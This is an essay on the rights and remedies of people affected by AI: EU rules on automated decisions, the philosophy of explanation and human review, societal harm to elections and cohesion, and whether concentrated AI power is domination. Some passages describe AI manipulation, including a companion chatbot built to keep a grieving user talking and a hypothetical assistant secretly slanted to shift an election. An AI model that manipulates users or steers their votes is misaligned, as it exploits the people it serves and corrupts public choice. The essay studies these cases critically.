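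The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let both credit agencies and banks avoid the rule. An agency could calculate a score automatically and say that the bank had made the decision, while the bank could say that one of its employees had. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which told the applicant the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no useful right against anyone, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never object.

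In February 2025 the Court ruled on what such an agency must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had turned down a customer for a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer could not afford it. The GDPR gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the agency must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

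Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision based on an AI system's output. The system's use must be on the act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must also significantly affect someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives her no right to have the decision reconsidered.

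The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 86 but made it less useful. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they postponed the main high-risk rules for listed uses until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which has applied since August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Courts may have to decide whether anybody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank might therefore avoid Article 86 for years by keeping its old software.

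This makes the GDPR more important, and the EU is revising that too. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the Commission's proposal. Its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) says the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something more permissive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states had apparently dropped this change from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that they must still negotiate the final wording with the European Parliament, which had not adopted its own position. Until they agree on a new law, Article 22 remains as the Court has interpreted it.

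### Why explanations, and why humans?

These laws still need a moral justification, since explanations cost money and human reviewers are slow. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases a moral right to explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. If the Austrian customer knows which rules the agency applied, they can plan ahead, perhaps by paying off a debt before applying again. They can also notice that the agency used someone else's records and hold it responsible. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is important enough to give decision-makers a duty to explain, which makes hers an interest-theory argument. A choice theorist could reach a similar conclusion, because a right to contest a decision gives people little control if they can't tell whether the decision is worth contesting.

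Pamuk argues that some explanations make people more dependent. The Court suggested that agencies might tell customers how different data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. An immigration system might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank. This gives her the power to get what she wants. But several changes would usually have been enough, and whoever designs the system chooses which ones to mention. She cannot check the reasoning behind the advice, and if she badly needs the permit she has little choice but to follow it, so the state gains power over her. In a child protection case, a system could tell parents to give up alcohol or move house if they want to keep their child.

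Human social workers make such demands too. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a social worker, and that an algorithm's demands are less likely to make sense to them. Families who comply also confirm the patterns that the algorithm relies on, which makes it harder to reform. Her argument is persuasive for parents, who cannot take their case to another state, but weaker for the Austrian customer, who can try another phone company. In both cases it supports giving people reasons they can dispute as well as instructions, rather than telling them less. Pamuk would prefer that officials justify whole systems to the public by politically agreed standards, which goes beyond what any one person can demand for her own case.

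An explanation does not require a human decision-maker. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers whether people have a right to have a human decide. He concludes that no general right follows from arguments about accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for the state to treat them as individuals, or effects on third parties. Human officials can also be biased and inaccurate, and often cannot say exactly why they decided as they did. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court if a system were unreliable or discriminatory.

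John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), thinks such comparisons give too much weight to whether the outcome is correct. When a judge sends someone to prison, it also matters that she can explain the sentence, is accountable for it, and is subject to the same law. Software might give an equally good sentence, but it cannot be held accountable for it. Tasioulas concludes that something of value may be lost when machines replace judges, but not that this should never happen.

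Their disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the value of a human decision depends on what is at stake. A defendant has good reason to want a person to take responsibility for condemning him. Someone who wants a €10 phone contract mostly wants a quick, accurate answer, so Huq's right would serve her better. Human review on request is a sensible compromise for many cases in between, such as loans and benefits. But it is worth little if the reviewer handles hundreds of cases a day and almost always approves what the software recommends.

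### Remedies

The mildest remedy is disclosure. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the act's transparency rules now cover AI that interacts directly with people, so the widower's chatbot has to make clear that it is a machine. He already knew that, and it would help him more to learn that the company trains it to keep him talking. Disclosure matters more where people don't know that a system exists. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing program in February 2017, but residents learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers, so nobody could have contested its predictions before then.

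Refusal is more powerful, but only if people have an alternative. A tenant who refuses automated screening gains nothing if every landlord in town uses it. The power to refuse also depends on whether the law makes companies get consent first or leaves people to object afterwards. The Paypers, drawing on an account by the campaign group noyb, reports that the member states' text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Companies would then generally not need consent. People could still object in some cases, but many would not know that their data was being used.

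Explanation and human review can correct a decision about one person. They are the right remedies for a loan applicant whose records an agency mixed up with a stranger's. But if the system is biased against everyone in her district, a reviewer who approves her loan does not help her neighbours.

Damages compensate people after a wrong. The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, though claimants must prove that they suffered actual damage. The AI Act has no compensation scheme. The widower could complain to a regulator, and if the same company made both the chatbot and the underlying model, the EU's AI Office would normally handle the case. The text published by the Future of Life Institute lets that office inspect and fine the company, but the fines go into the EU budget,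 so he would have to seek compensation under other law. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Radsch counts more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.ai over serious harms, some of them to children. Damages are much less useful to people whose losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit.

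Legislators can instead place stricter duties on companies from the start. Radsch points out that chatbot makers do not owe their users the kind of duty of loyalty that lawyers owe their clients. If they did, the widower could complain that the company trained the chatbot to raise its renewal rate at his expense, without having to prove that a particular plea changed his plans. But courts would have to work out what loyalty means for a product that millions of people use for different purposes.

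A ban on a specific practice is easier to apply. The preamble to the European Union's 2026 regulation defends the ban on intimate images as a justified limit on free expression, partly because it is narrow. A company that sells a general image generator must have reasonable and adequate safeguards, but it need not guarantee that nobody will misuse the product. Legislators could write an equally narrow rule against companion chatbots that claim to suffer when their users log off. A regulator could check compliance by reading the chatbot's messages, without showing that a user would otherwise have visited his sister. The chatbot company would probably look for other ways to keep users talking, so the rule would need regular revision.

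## Who can complain when the harm is to society rather than to a person?

A complaint about rights requires someone who has been wronged. The widower with the companion chatbot qualifies, and so does a student who loses her visa because software misread a joke. But many people who object to AI have no complaint about how it has treated them. They think it is damaging elections, courts or public trust, and it is less obvious that they are entitled to complain about that.

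### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha sorts the harms of AI by whose interests they damage. Suppose police use a facial recognition system that works badly on dark skin. If it leads officers to stop an innocent Black man, he suffers an individual harm. The collective harm is the sum of the harms to everyone the system misidentifies in this way. A societal harm damages an interest of society at large, in this case the interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. All residents share that interest, whatever their skin colour and whether or not the system ever scans them.

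A resident's interest in living among equals differs from the stopped man's interest in not being stopped. The police could compensate everyone they had wrongly stopped without satisfying the resident's interest. Smuha could keep this distinction while accepting most of what a sceptic might say, which is that the resident's interest is one more individual interest that many people happen to have.

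Smuha also discusses officials who rely on software they cannot assess. An official who approves a benefits decision without understanding how the software reached it can't really answer for its legality. The claimant has an interest in officials being answerable to the law, and so do people who will never claim benefits.

She gives three reasons why individual claims tend to miss societal harm:

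- The knowledge gap problem is that people often don't know an AI system has affected them, or know it but can't prove it.
- The threshold problem is that each person's loss may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, even if the damage to society is large.
- The egocentrism problem is that people agree to a practice in return for something they want, and may not know or care what it does to everyone else.

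Better disclosure would narrow the knowledge gap, and cheaper lawsuits would lower the threshold for bringing one. The egocentrism problem is harder to solve, because a person's consent can remove her own complaint but not anyone else's.

Salomé Viljoen, in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, explains why that limit matters for AI. Privacy law mostly deals with what she calls vertical relations, between a person and the company that collects her data. But companies collect data largely to draw conclusions about other people. If a woman sends her saliva to a genetic testing firm, the firm also learns about her brothers. If she lets Google record that she is a cat-loving millennial who lets her phone battery die, advertisers can use what they learn to influence others like her. Viljoen calls these relations between data subjects horizontal. Although nobody can consent on another person's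 behalf, one person's consent routinely exposes others, and rights to see, correct or delete one's own data do little to protect the people exposed this way.

This doesn't make every such use wrong. Doctors use what they learn from one patient to treat the next, and few people object. Viljoen agrees that some data collection may be permissible or even required. Her test is whether it creates or worsens unequal relations such as exploitation or domination. Her argument shows that individual consent cannot settle whether a practice is acceptable, but it leaves open which practices are unacceptable.

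### A shifted election

Imagine a country with 10 million voters, evenly split between a Blue party and a Green party. Four million of them use the same AI assistant. Over a year of ordinary conversations, a net 1 in 100 of these users, or 40,000 voters, switch from Blue to Green. The Greens win by 5,040,000 to 4,960,000, a margin of 80,000 votes or 0.8 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the persuasion experiments described earlier moved far more than 1 in 100 people in a single conversation, at least for a while.

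A user who changed sides probably thinks the Greens had the better arguments. Even if she suspects the assistant of steering her, she can't show that she would otherwise have voted Blue, since people change their minds before every election. A user who didn't change sides lost nothing through her own conversations. The six million other voters never dealt with the company, and officials counted their votes correctly. The Blue leader lost something, but she never had a right to anyone's support, and she would struggle to prove that the assistant decided the result.

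Outsiders would struggle even to detect the shift. If researchers polled 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users, random error alone could move the difference between the groups by about 1.4 percentage points either way, more than the one-point effect they were looking for. Users may also be younger or richer than non-users, which could itself explain a difference in their views. The company could do much better with a randomised trial like the one suggested for the widower's chatbot. If it gave 500,000 users a version designed to be even-handed and kept another 500,000 on the usual one, the random error would be about 0.2 points.

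Whether the shift of 40,000 votes is a societal harm depends on why the votes moved, because Smuha, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. The company might have secretly trained the assistant to favour the Greens. The assistant might have picked up a slant in training that nobody noticed. Or it might have accurately explained the Blue tax plan to people who turned out to dislike it, as a good newspaper would have done.

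In the last case nobody has been wronged. Deliberate, secret favouritism wrongs the public, because voters have an interest in choosing their government on fair terms. The unnoticed slant is between the two. Nobody meant to influence the election, but a company with four million users in an electorate of ten million can foresee that a slant might decide it. If the company could have tested for a slant and didn't, it was negligent, and voters can reasonably object to that whichever party they support.

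Courts can sometimes protect an election without a complaint from a voter who has suffered a loss. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election on its own initiative. Its reasons included the opaque use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. But the ruling threw out the votes of more than nine million people, and critics said the authorities had published little evidence that manipulation had changed the result. Preventing manipulation would be much better than undoing an election afterwards.

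### Can anyone have a right to a shared good?

Fair elections, shared knowledge and social cohesion benefit nearly everybody, so it is hard to say who has a right to them. Joseph Raz's interest theory, described earlier, seems to rule out an individual right to live in a tolerant and cultured society. People have a real interest in living in such a society, but one person's interest is too slight to oblige everyone else to create it for her sake. Likewise, one voter's wish for healthier public debate can't by itself justify burdens on every developer and user of AI.

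Raz leaves room for protecting such goods. *Right‐Based Moralities*, a related essay of his, holds that some fundamental moral duties do not derive from anybody's rights. A developer might therefore have a duty not to corrupt public debate even if no individual has a right that it refrain. It is then unclear who is entitled to complain if the developer breaks that duty.

Raz's account of collective rights does more to answer this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, he thinks that people hold a right jointly if their combined interests in a public good, as members of a group, justify a duty that no single member's interest would justify. *Group Rights* gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic, which might have a duty to build a network of walkways for the safety of all its pedestrians, though not for the safety of one. Similarly, 10 million voters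 may have a claim that none of them has alone. One voter can't waive that claim for the rest, so consent by the assistant's users would not remove it.

The burden on those who would bear the duty also matters. Raz's argument is most convincing when the proposed duty would fall on everybody, such as a duty to be cultured. It is weaker against a demand that a few large companies test their assistants for political slant, which would burden them, but far less than requiring ten million people to change how they live.

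Other philosophers think it is a mistake to start, as Raz does, from individual interests. In *Can communal goods be human rights?* (1987), Jeremy Waldron examined the claim, then newly fashionable, that there are human rights to peace, development and a healthy environment. According to Marmor's *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* (2001), Waldron holds that some goods are valuable only to the members of a group considered together. The conviviality of a party is an example. It cannot be divided among the guests, and one guest's pleasure in it makes no sense apart from the pleasure of the others. If so, weighing each guest's interest separately misses what is good about the party, and individuals cannot have a right to its conviviality.

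Denise Réaume makes a similar point with what she calls participatory goods. Clean air is a public good, but each person breathes it separately and would benefit just as much if she were the only one breathing it. So a factory that pollutes it may violate each resident's right. An orchestra is different because its members produce and enjoy the music together. Réaume argues that if there is a right to a good of this kind, a group must hold it. A violinist may have her own right to join in, but any right to have an orchestra at all is not hers alone.

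Marmor replies that Waldron confuses the party, which is convivial, with the guests, who each benefit from it as individuals. James Morauta, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, argues that the logic of rights allows one person to have a right to a participatory good. Such a right would be very odd morally, though. If a single citizen had a right that her nation govern itself, everyone else would have to live in a self-governing nation because she was entitled to it, not because they were. Morauta seems right about the logic, but the oddity is a good reason to treat claims to participatory goods as joint claims.

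AI might damage both goods that a person can enjoy alone and goods that people can only enjoy together. Like clean air, a reliable public record of, for instance, election results or vaccine trials can benefit one reader on her own. Somebody who misses a vote because an AI assistant invented the polling hours has an individual complaint. But political argument also depends on people knowing that their opponents start from roughly the same facts, and nobody can have that shared knowledge alone. The rule of law is both kinds of good. Each defendant has a right to a lawful trial, but the integrity of the courts also matters, as Smuha says, to people who never go to court.

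Cohesion fits Réaume's description best. A woman can't enjoy the full value of mutual trust if she trusts her neighbours but they don't trust her. So cohesion is the best candidate for a group right, although, on the evidence so far, AI's effects on it are also the hardest to measure.

On Réaume's account, a group with such a right can demand that outsiders not interfere with its good, and perhaps that they help to sustain it, but it can't force its own members to take part. An office worker who asks a chatbot for ideas because she finds her colleagues tiresome violates nobody's right, even if the office becomes less friendly. But a company that designs its chatbot to talk her out of seeing her colleagues may violate the group's right, because it is an outsider interfering with the group's good.

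### Cohesion against dissent

Governments and majorities have often used appeals to unity against people who had good reason to complain. In 1963 eight white clergymen in Alabama published "A Call for Unity", which urged Black residents of Birmingham to stop supporting street protests. Martin Luther King replied from jail that the tension already existed and the protesters were only bringing it to the surface. Rules for AI can serve the same purpose as the clergymen's statement. China's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid content that undermines national unity or social stability, which could cover much ordinary criticism.

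Marmor explains why this danger is inherent in a right to a common good. People can enjoy solidarity or a national culture only if enough others value it too. If one person had a right to it, others would have a duty to value it, and a liberal society shouldn't tell people what to value. Réaume goes further and thinks willing participation cannot be a duty, because nobody can compel it. Marmor disagrees, since parents may have a duty to love their children even though nobody can make them. He thinks a duty to value a common good is possible but would be wrong.

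He does accept that people can have duties to act in certain ways. For example, a citizen who thinks elections are a sham must still not forge ballots. He also distinguishes a right to a common good from a right to the conditions that sustain it. He argues that members of a minority culture can claim a share of resources that gives their culture a chance to survive alongside the majority's, but they can't claim a right to have their own young people cherish it.

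On this approach, protecting cohesion means protecting the conditions for disagreement and leaving people to disagree. A law could require that voters be able to check the count, that campaigns tell voters when a machine is writing to them, and that an AI assistant not secretly favour one party. These rules don't require anyone to trust the winner or be polite. A rough test of a rule is whether its supporters would still accept it if it helped the other side. A ban on hidden political slant passes because it protects voters of every party, but a ban on "divisive" answers fails because whoever enforces it has to decide which opinions are divisive.

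Trust is worth protecting only where the institution deserves it. A journalist who exposes a rigged count does voters a service, even though she makes them trust the authorities less. A survey that shows falling trust therefore doesn't establish a harm, even if AI caused the fall.

This reply doesn't completely remove the danger, because someone has to decide what the conditions of disagreement include. Shared facts are the hardest case. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks and said they were not effective in protecting the general public from the coronavirus. By early April the government was recommending that people cover their faces. An assistant that had to repeat official advice would have spread a mistake for several weeks and made it harder to correct. It is safer to protect people's access to evidence and their ability to challenge official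 claims than to protect any list of facts. People who think some falsehoods do enough damage to justify removing them will object, and they are surely right about narrow questions such as the date of an election.

### Remedies from environmental law

Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies because pollution has many of the same features. It may do its damage years later, each polluter may contribute only a little, and it may harm people in another city who had no say in the decision. The analogy is imperfect because, as she admits, an oil spill is much easier to see and measure than a decline in the rule of law. People also disagree more about what counts as healthy public debate than about what counts as clean water.

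**Impact assessment.** In the EU, developers of projects likely to have significant environmental effects must assess those effects, and the public can comment before the authorities decide. Smuha proposes the same for AI. A welfare office that wanted to use AI in its decisions would first have to publish an assessment of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and anyone could respond. Raz (1988) gives this some philosophical support in *The Nature of Rights*. He argues that the right to political participation justifies new duties as circumstances change, and that in a modern bureaucratic state it requires governments to publish their plans before deciding.

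The EU's AI Act includes only part of Smuha's proposal. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that use AI to score borrowers, will have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. They must notify a regulator of the results, but nobody has to invite public comment. This duty is among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2027. Canada has required federal departments to complete and publish assessments of their automated decision systems since 2020, but the public has no general right to comment first.

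Smuha wants a new or existing agency to independently collect and publish information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. The EU has no such agency in 2026. The AI Act creates a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to risks from the most capable models, but their job is not to track public trust or the quality of court decisions over time. Tracking these would require good measures of both. Smuha suggests breaking abstract interests into parts, as existing indexes of the rule of law do.

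EU law has gone further in making companies examine their own effects on society. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services create systemic risks to public interests, including civic discourse and elections. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check their work, approved researchers can request data, and the Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

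It is less clear how far the Digital Services Act covers AI assistants. A chatbot used for private conversations is not obviously a platform or a search engine, though one that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. However, the duties apply only once the Commission has designated a service.

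The AI Act partly fills this gap. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the act defines to include negative effects on "society as a whole". The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks to examine. That would cover an assistant secretly trained to favour the Greens, but it might not cover an unintended slant that works through honest-sounding arguments.

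Regulators may be slow or timid, so it also matters who can make them act. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 environmental treaty, gives the public three kinds of rights. Anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. People can take part in certain decisions, and the authority must take their comments into account. They can also go to court, though the treaty lets countries limit who can sue, whereas Smuha describes this right as belonging to all members of society. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements are treated as having a sufficient interest to challenge many decisions. The EU has also added a way to challenge acts of its own institutions. If 4,000 people from at least five member states show a sufficient public interest, they can demand a review without proving that the act harmed any of them.

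No equivalent treaty exists for AI. Smuha criticised the original 2021 proposal for the AI Act because it gave citizens and campaign groups no right even to complain to a regulator. Under the final act, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken its rules has been able to complain to a national authority since August 2026, whether or not they have been harmed. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and complaints can cover fewer rules until the high-risk rules apply. For general-purpose models, the act gives a formal right to complain only to companies that build products on them.

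National law is sometimes more generous about who can sue. The Netherlands lets organisations sue to protect general interests, and in 2020 a coalition of them challenged SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The coalition still won on the basis of an individual right, because the court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government then stopped using the system.

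Aggregate litigation, in which one lawsuit covers many people, is the usual answer to the threshold problem, since a loss of €5 each becomes worth suing over when four million people have suffered it. It can also help where a harm shows up only in statistics. If a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 125, no patient can prove that hers is one of the extra 25. In 1984 the American legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed that courts make polluters pay in proportion to the risk they create, so that each of the 125 patients would receive a fifth of full damages. Courts have mostly been reluctant to do this, but it would suit a case in which an AI assistant steered an unknown fraction of its users into expensive loans. It doesn't suit the election, because there is no sensible way to price a fraction of a vote.

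Claims of harm to society are hard to bring in American federal courts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for the error, because the agency had not sent the others' reports to any lender or other business during the period at issue. A court that does not count an unsent false terrorism alert in a person's own file as a concrete harm is unlikely to count damage to public debate as one.

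EU law is more flexible. Under rules that have applied since 2023, approved consumer organisations can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any individual consumer has lost anything. These rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The organisation must still show a breach that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests, a test that suits cases about misleading loan advice better than cases about a slanted election. If the assistant's slant towards the Greens arose by accident, and its maker had carried out every test the law requires, a consumer organisation might well be entitled to bring a case but have no breach to base it on.

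## Is concentrated power wrong even when it is used well?

Suppose the company in the election example tests its assistant carefully and finds no slant. It breaks no law, deceives nobody and gives four million people good advice, so there are no grounds for an objection based on harm. But the company could still change the assistant tomorrow, and some philosophers think people can already object to its power to do so.

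### Lazar's argument

Lazar argues that power needs more justification than its good results can provide. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Some agents use AI to exercise power over other people, by affecting their interests, options, beliefs or desires.
2. Whatever its holder uses it for, power over others faces presumptive objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination.
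3. Good results may outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them, because they are objections to the power and not to its results.
4. So power over others is fully justified only if its holder uses it for good ends, in the right way, and has the authority to use it.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Power can restrict freedom by interfering with people's choices or leaving them with too few good options. But AI also gives people new options, and Lazar accepts that more power does not always mean less freedom. He thinks power conflicts more deeply with social equality. Equal citizens have the same basic rights and the same opportunity to shape the terms on which they live together. If one person sets rules for another but not vice versa, they are unequal even if the rules are kind. Beyond equal opportunity, self-determination requires that enough people actually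 shape those terms according to their values.

An objection to concentrated power still stands even when good results outweigh it. For example, a company might be right to seize control of a town's water supply to stop a poisoning, but the residents could still demand control back afterwards.

Lazar turns the argument into three tests. Under the "what" test, power must serve justified ends. Under the "how" test, its holder must follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and letting people contest decisions and remove those who abuse their position. Under the "who" test, the people exercising power must have the authority to do so.

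His example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities hoped phones could identify people whom a patient had been near but had forgotten or never known. A central database would have made this information most useful to human contact tracers, but it would also have recorded who had met whom. Apple and Google, whose software ran nearly every smartphone, chose privacy and offered a Bluetooth system that warned contacts without a central record, so it could not help human tracers. Britain tried to build a centralised app without this system and gave up in June 2020, after a trial in which the app detected only 4% of iPhones.

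The companies' choice may well pass the "what" test, since hundreds of academics had publicly warned against centralised databases. It does less well on "how", because a health ministry that disagreed had nowhere to appeal. Lazar's main complaint is about "who", because he thinks the health authorities of liberal democracies should have made the decision, even if Apple and Google weighed the values correctly. The companies couldn't avoid exercising some power, since somebody had to design the system, but they could have built both versions and let governments choose. Their best defence is that dictators could then have chosen the centralised version too, and used its list of everyone's contacts to find dissidents.

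The second premise still faces an objection. A popular novelist can change what millions of people want, yet hardly anyone thinks she needs authorisation. Lazar replies that his strictest standards apply to governing, meaning setting and enforcing rules for others, and that authority matters more as an institution pervades more of people's lives. His argument is therefore strong against a company that decides which public health systems phones can support, but weak against one that makes a popular photo filter.

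### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's theory of domination explains why power might matter even if nobody uses it. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) develops an idea from ancient Rome, which is why philosophers call the theory republican. A slave might have a kind master who never gives him an order. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that people are unfree when others interfere with their choices, so on his view this slave is free as long as his master leaves him alone. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree all along, because he can do as he likes only while his master is willing to let him. Berlin compared free choice to having all the doors open, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can close them.

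Berlin himself gave a good argument for going further when he pointed out that a prisoner does not become free by learning to like prison. In a 2011 article, Pettit replied that, by the same reasoning, a slave does not become free by charming his master into leaving him alone.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) uses Pettit's 1996 definition of domination, which holds that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misrepresenting it. The choices that matter most are basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and changing jobs, which people need to function in their society. Which liberties are basic varies with technology. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can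 look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People can pass this test even if their wealth is unequal.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, treats a master's power over a slave as a reason for concern separate from the risk that the master will turn nasty, though he agrees that the risk matters. A sceptic might say that the risk is the slave's only real problem. We can test this by comparing two people who face the same risk. Suppose Anna has a 1% chance of losing her shop to a flood this year, and Ben has a 1% chance of losing his to a landlord who can evict him on a whim. Their expected losses are the same, but only Ben has a reason to flatter someone to keep his shop, and he has that reason now, even if the landlord never evicts him.

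### An assistant that can change overnight

Suppose a tenants' association relies on an AI assistant to explain leases, draft letters and organise meetings. Millions of other people use the same assistant. Its provider could at any time instruct it to refuse help with rent strikes, or to describe tenancy law in landlords' favour. The provider has never done so, but such changes are easy to make. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation.

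The provider can misrepresent the tenants' options by making the assistant give misleading answers. It is less clear that refusing to help would interfere with the tenants. In Pettit's theory, an offer that people can decline merely adds an option, so withdrawing the help might only return the tenants to where they started. This is a good reply unless the tenants can no longer easily write their own letters, either because they have lost the skill or because landlords have started sending more paperwork than anyone can answer without an assistant.

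Whether the provider can act with impunity depends on the law. A deliberate lie about leases might breach consumer law, if somebody noticed and could prove it. But few laws restrict which subjects a provider may tell its assistant to avoid.

In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2025) argues that people in digital societies increasingly depend on AI systems to exercise their basic liberties, and that nobody can hold these systems to account because regulation is ineffective. Since every citizen has basic liberties, she concludes that all citizens of such societies live under domination. She blames an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation. Her dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, discusses sectors such as health care and argues that developers dominate the people affected by their systems through the distribution of decision-making power, the systems' technical limitations,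 and social structures that favour developers.

Maas's conclusion is too broad. The fact that everybody has a certain liberty doesn't show that everybody needs an unaccountable AI system to exercise it, and EU rules on automated decisions already make some systems contestable. But her argument helps identify the serious cases, such as that of a patient who can't easily refuse the software her hospital uses to diagnose her. The tenants' case is less serious because they can still hold a meeting without a chatbot.

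Maas also describes the AI system itself as having arbitrary power over people. This fits badly with Pettit's theory, in which a dominating agent must be aware of its power to interfere. Hamilton discusses an opposing argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that replacing officials' discretion with automated rules could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own. They add that citizens must have equal influence over whoever uses the algorithm, so that it does not simply transmit its creators' will. The tenants have no such influence over their provider.

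### Remote threats

Gerald Gaus thought that people count as unfree far too easily on Pettit's theory. In a 2003 article he imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who spent the 1990s looking after a battery of nuclear missiles as a hobby. The general never threatened anyone, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus admitted that he would have been a little less secure than he thought, but found it absurd that he would also have been less free, or that he would have become freer when the general gave up the missiles. Paul Sagar made a similar argument about markets in 2019. The oil exporters' cartel OPEC could raise its prices dramatically, so on the theory it seems to make everyone unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination". Domination is hardly worth complaining about if it is an unavoidable part of social life.

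Some republicans reply that the general dominates nobody because he has no social relationship with his potential victims. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this reply because people can depend on someone's will without knowing it. He accepts that the general threatens these people's freedom and uses the example to test institutions. If one man can keep nuclear missiles, then weapons inspections, law enforcement and international cooperation have failed, and better institutions could remove the threat. Bryan also says that OPEC and Google have dominating power, because neither competition nor global regulation effectively constrains them.

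He does exclude some threats: natural accidents, trivial interferences that leave people's status as citizens intact, and dangers that would arise only in a radically different world. He also admits that protecting everyone from distant threats would take extensive global rules, which would leave citizens less to decide for themselves.

Pettit narrows the theory further by counting only an existing agent's power to interfere as domination, not the possibility that such an agent will one day exist. For example, the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips could cut off a country if they all agreed to. If they have no understanding that they would do so, no group with this power exists yet, and people should worry about one only in proportion to how likely it is to form. But the companies would already dominate the country if each knew that the others would back it in cutting the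 country off. Pettit gives the example of a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer if each of them knows that the rest would support him in ordering the customer out.

Gaus's objection has little force in the case of the assistant, because its provider already exists, knows what power it has and could use it immediately. But Bryan's reply makes the theory less useful for setting priorities. If a general, a cartel and a chatbot company all dominate people, a government has to decide whose power to limit first by comparing how much each can do, to how many people, and how likely each is to do it. That comparison requires evidence about likely results, even though the argument began by setting results aside.

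### Leaving for another provider

The provider might say it is nothing like a master, because its customers can leave. This reply has some force in Pettit's theory, where domination comes in degrees and depends partly on how much the stronger party would lose by interfering. If customers can move to an equally good rival in an afternoon, and the provider loses money when they do, it has little power over them.

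Leaving is often harder than that, because customers adapt their data, working methods, security and staff training to one company's products, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. Competing models may also share a cloud service or chip supplier, so a customer who changes models may still depend on the same company. Marciniak argues that the risk to people's rights is greatest when they need a service to take part in economic or social life, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions, and cannot get those decisions reviewed. A patient may well face all four conditions at her hospital, while the tenants face only some of them as long as good alternatives exist.

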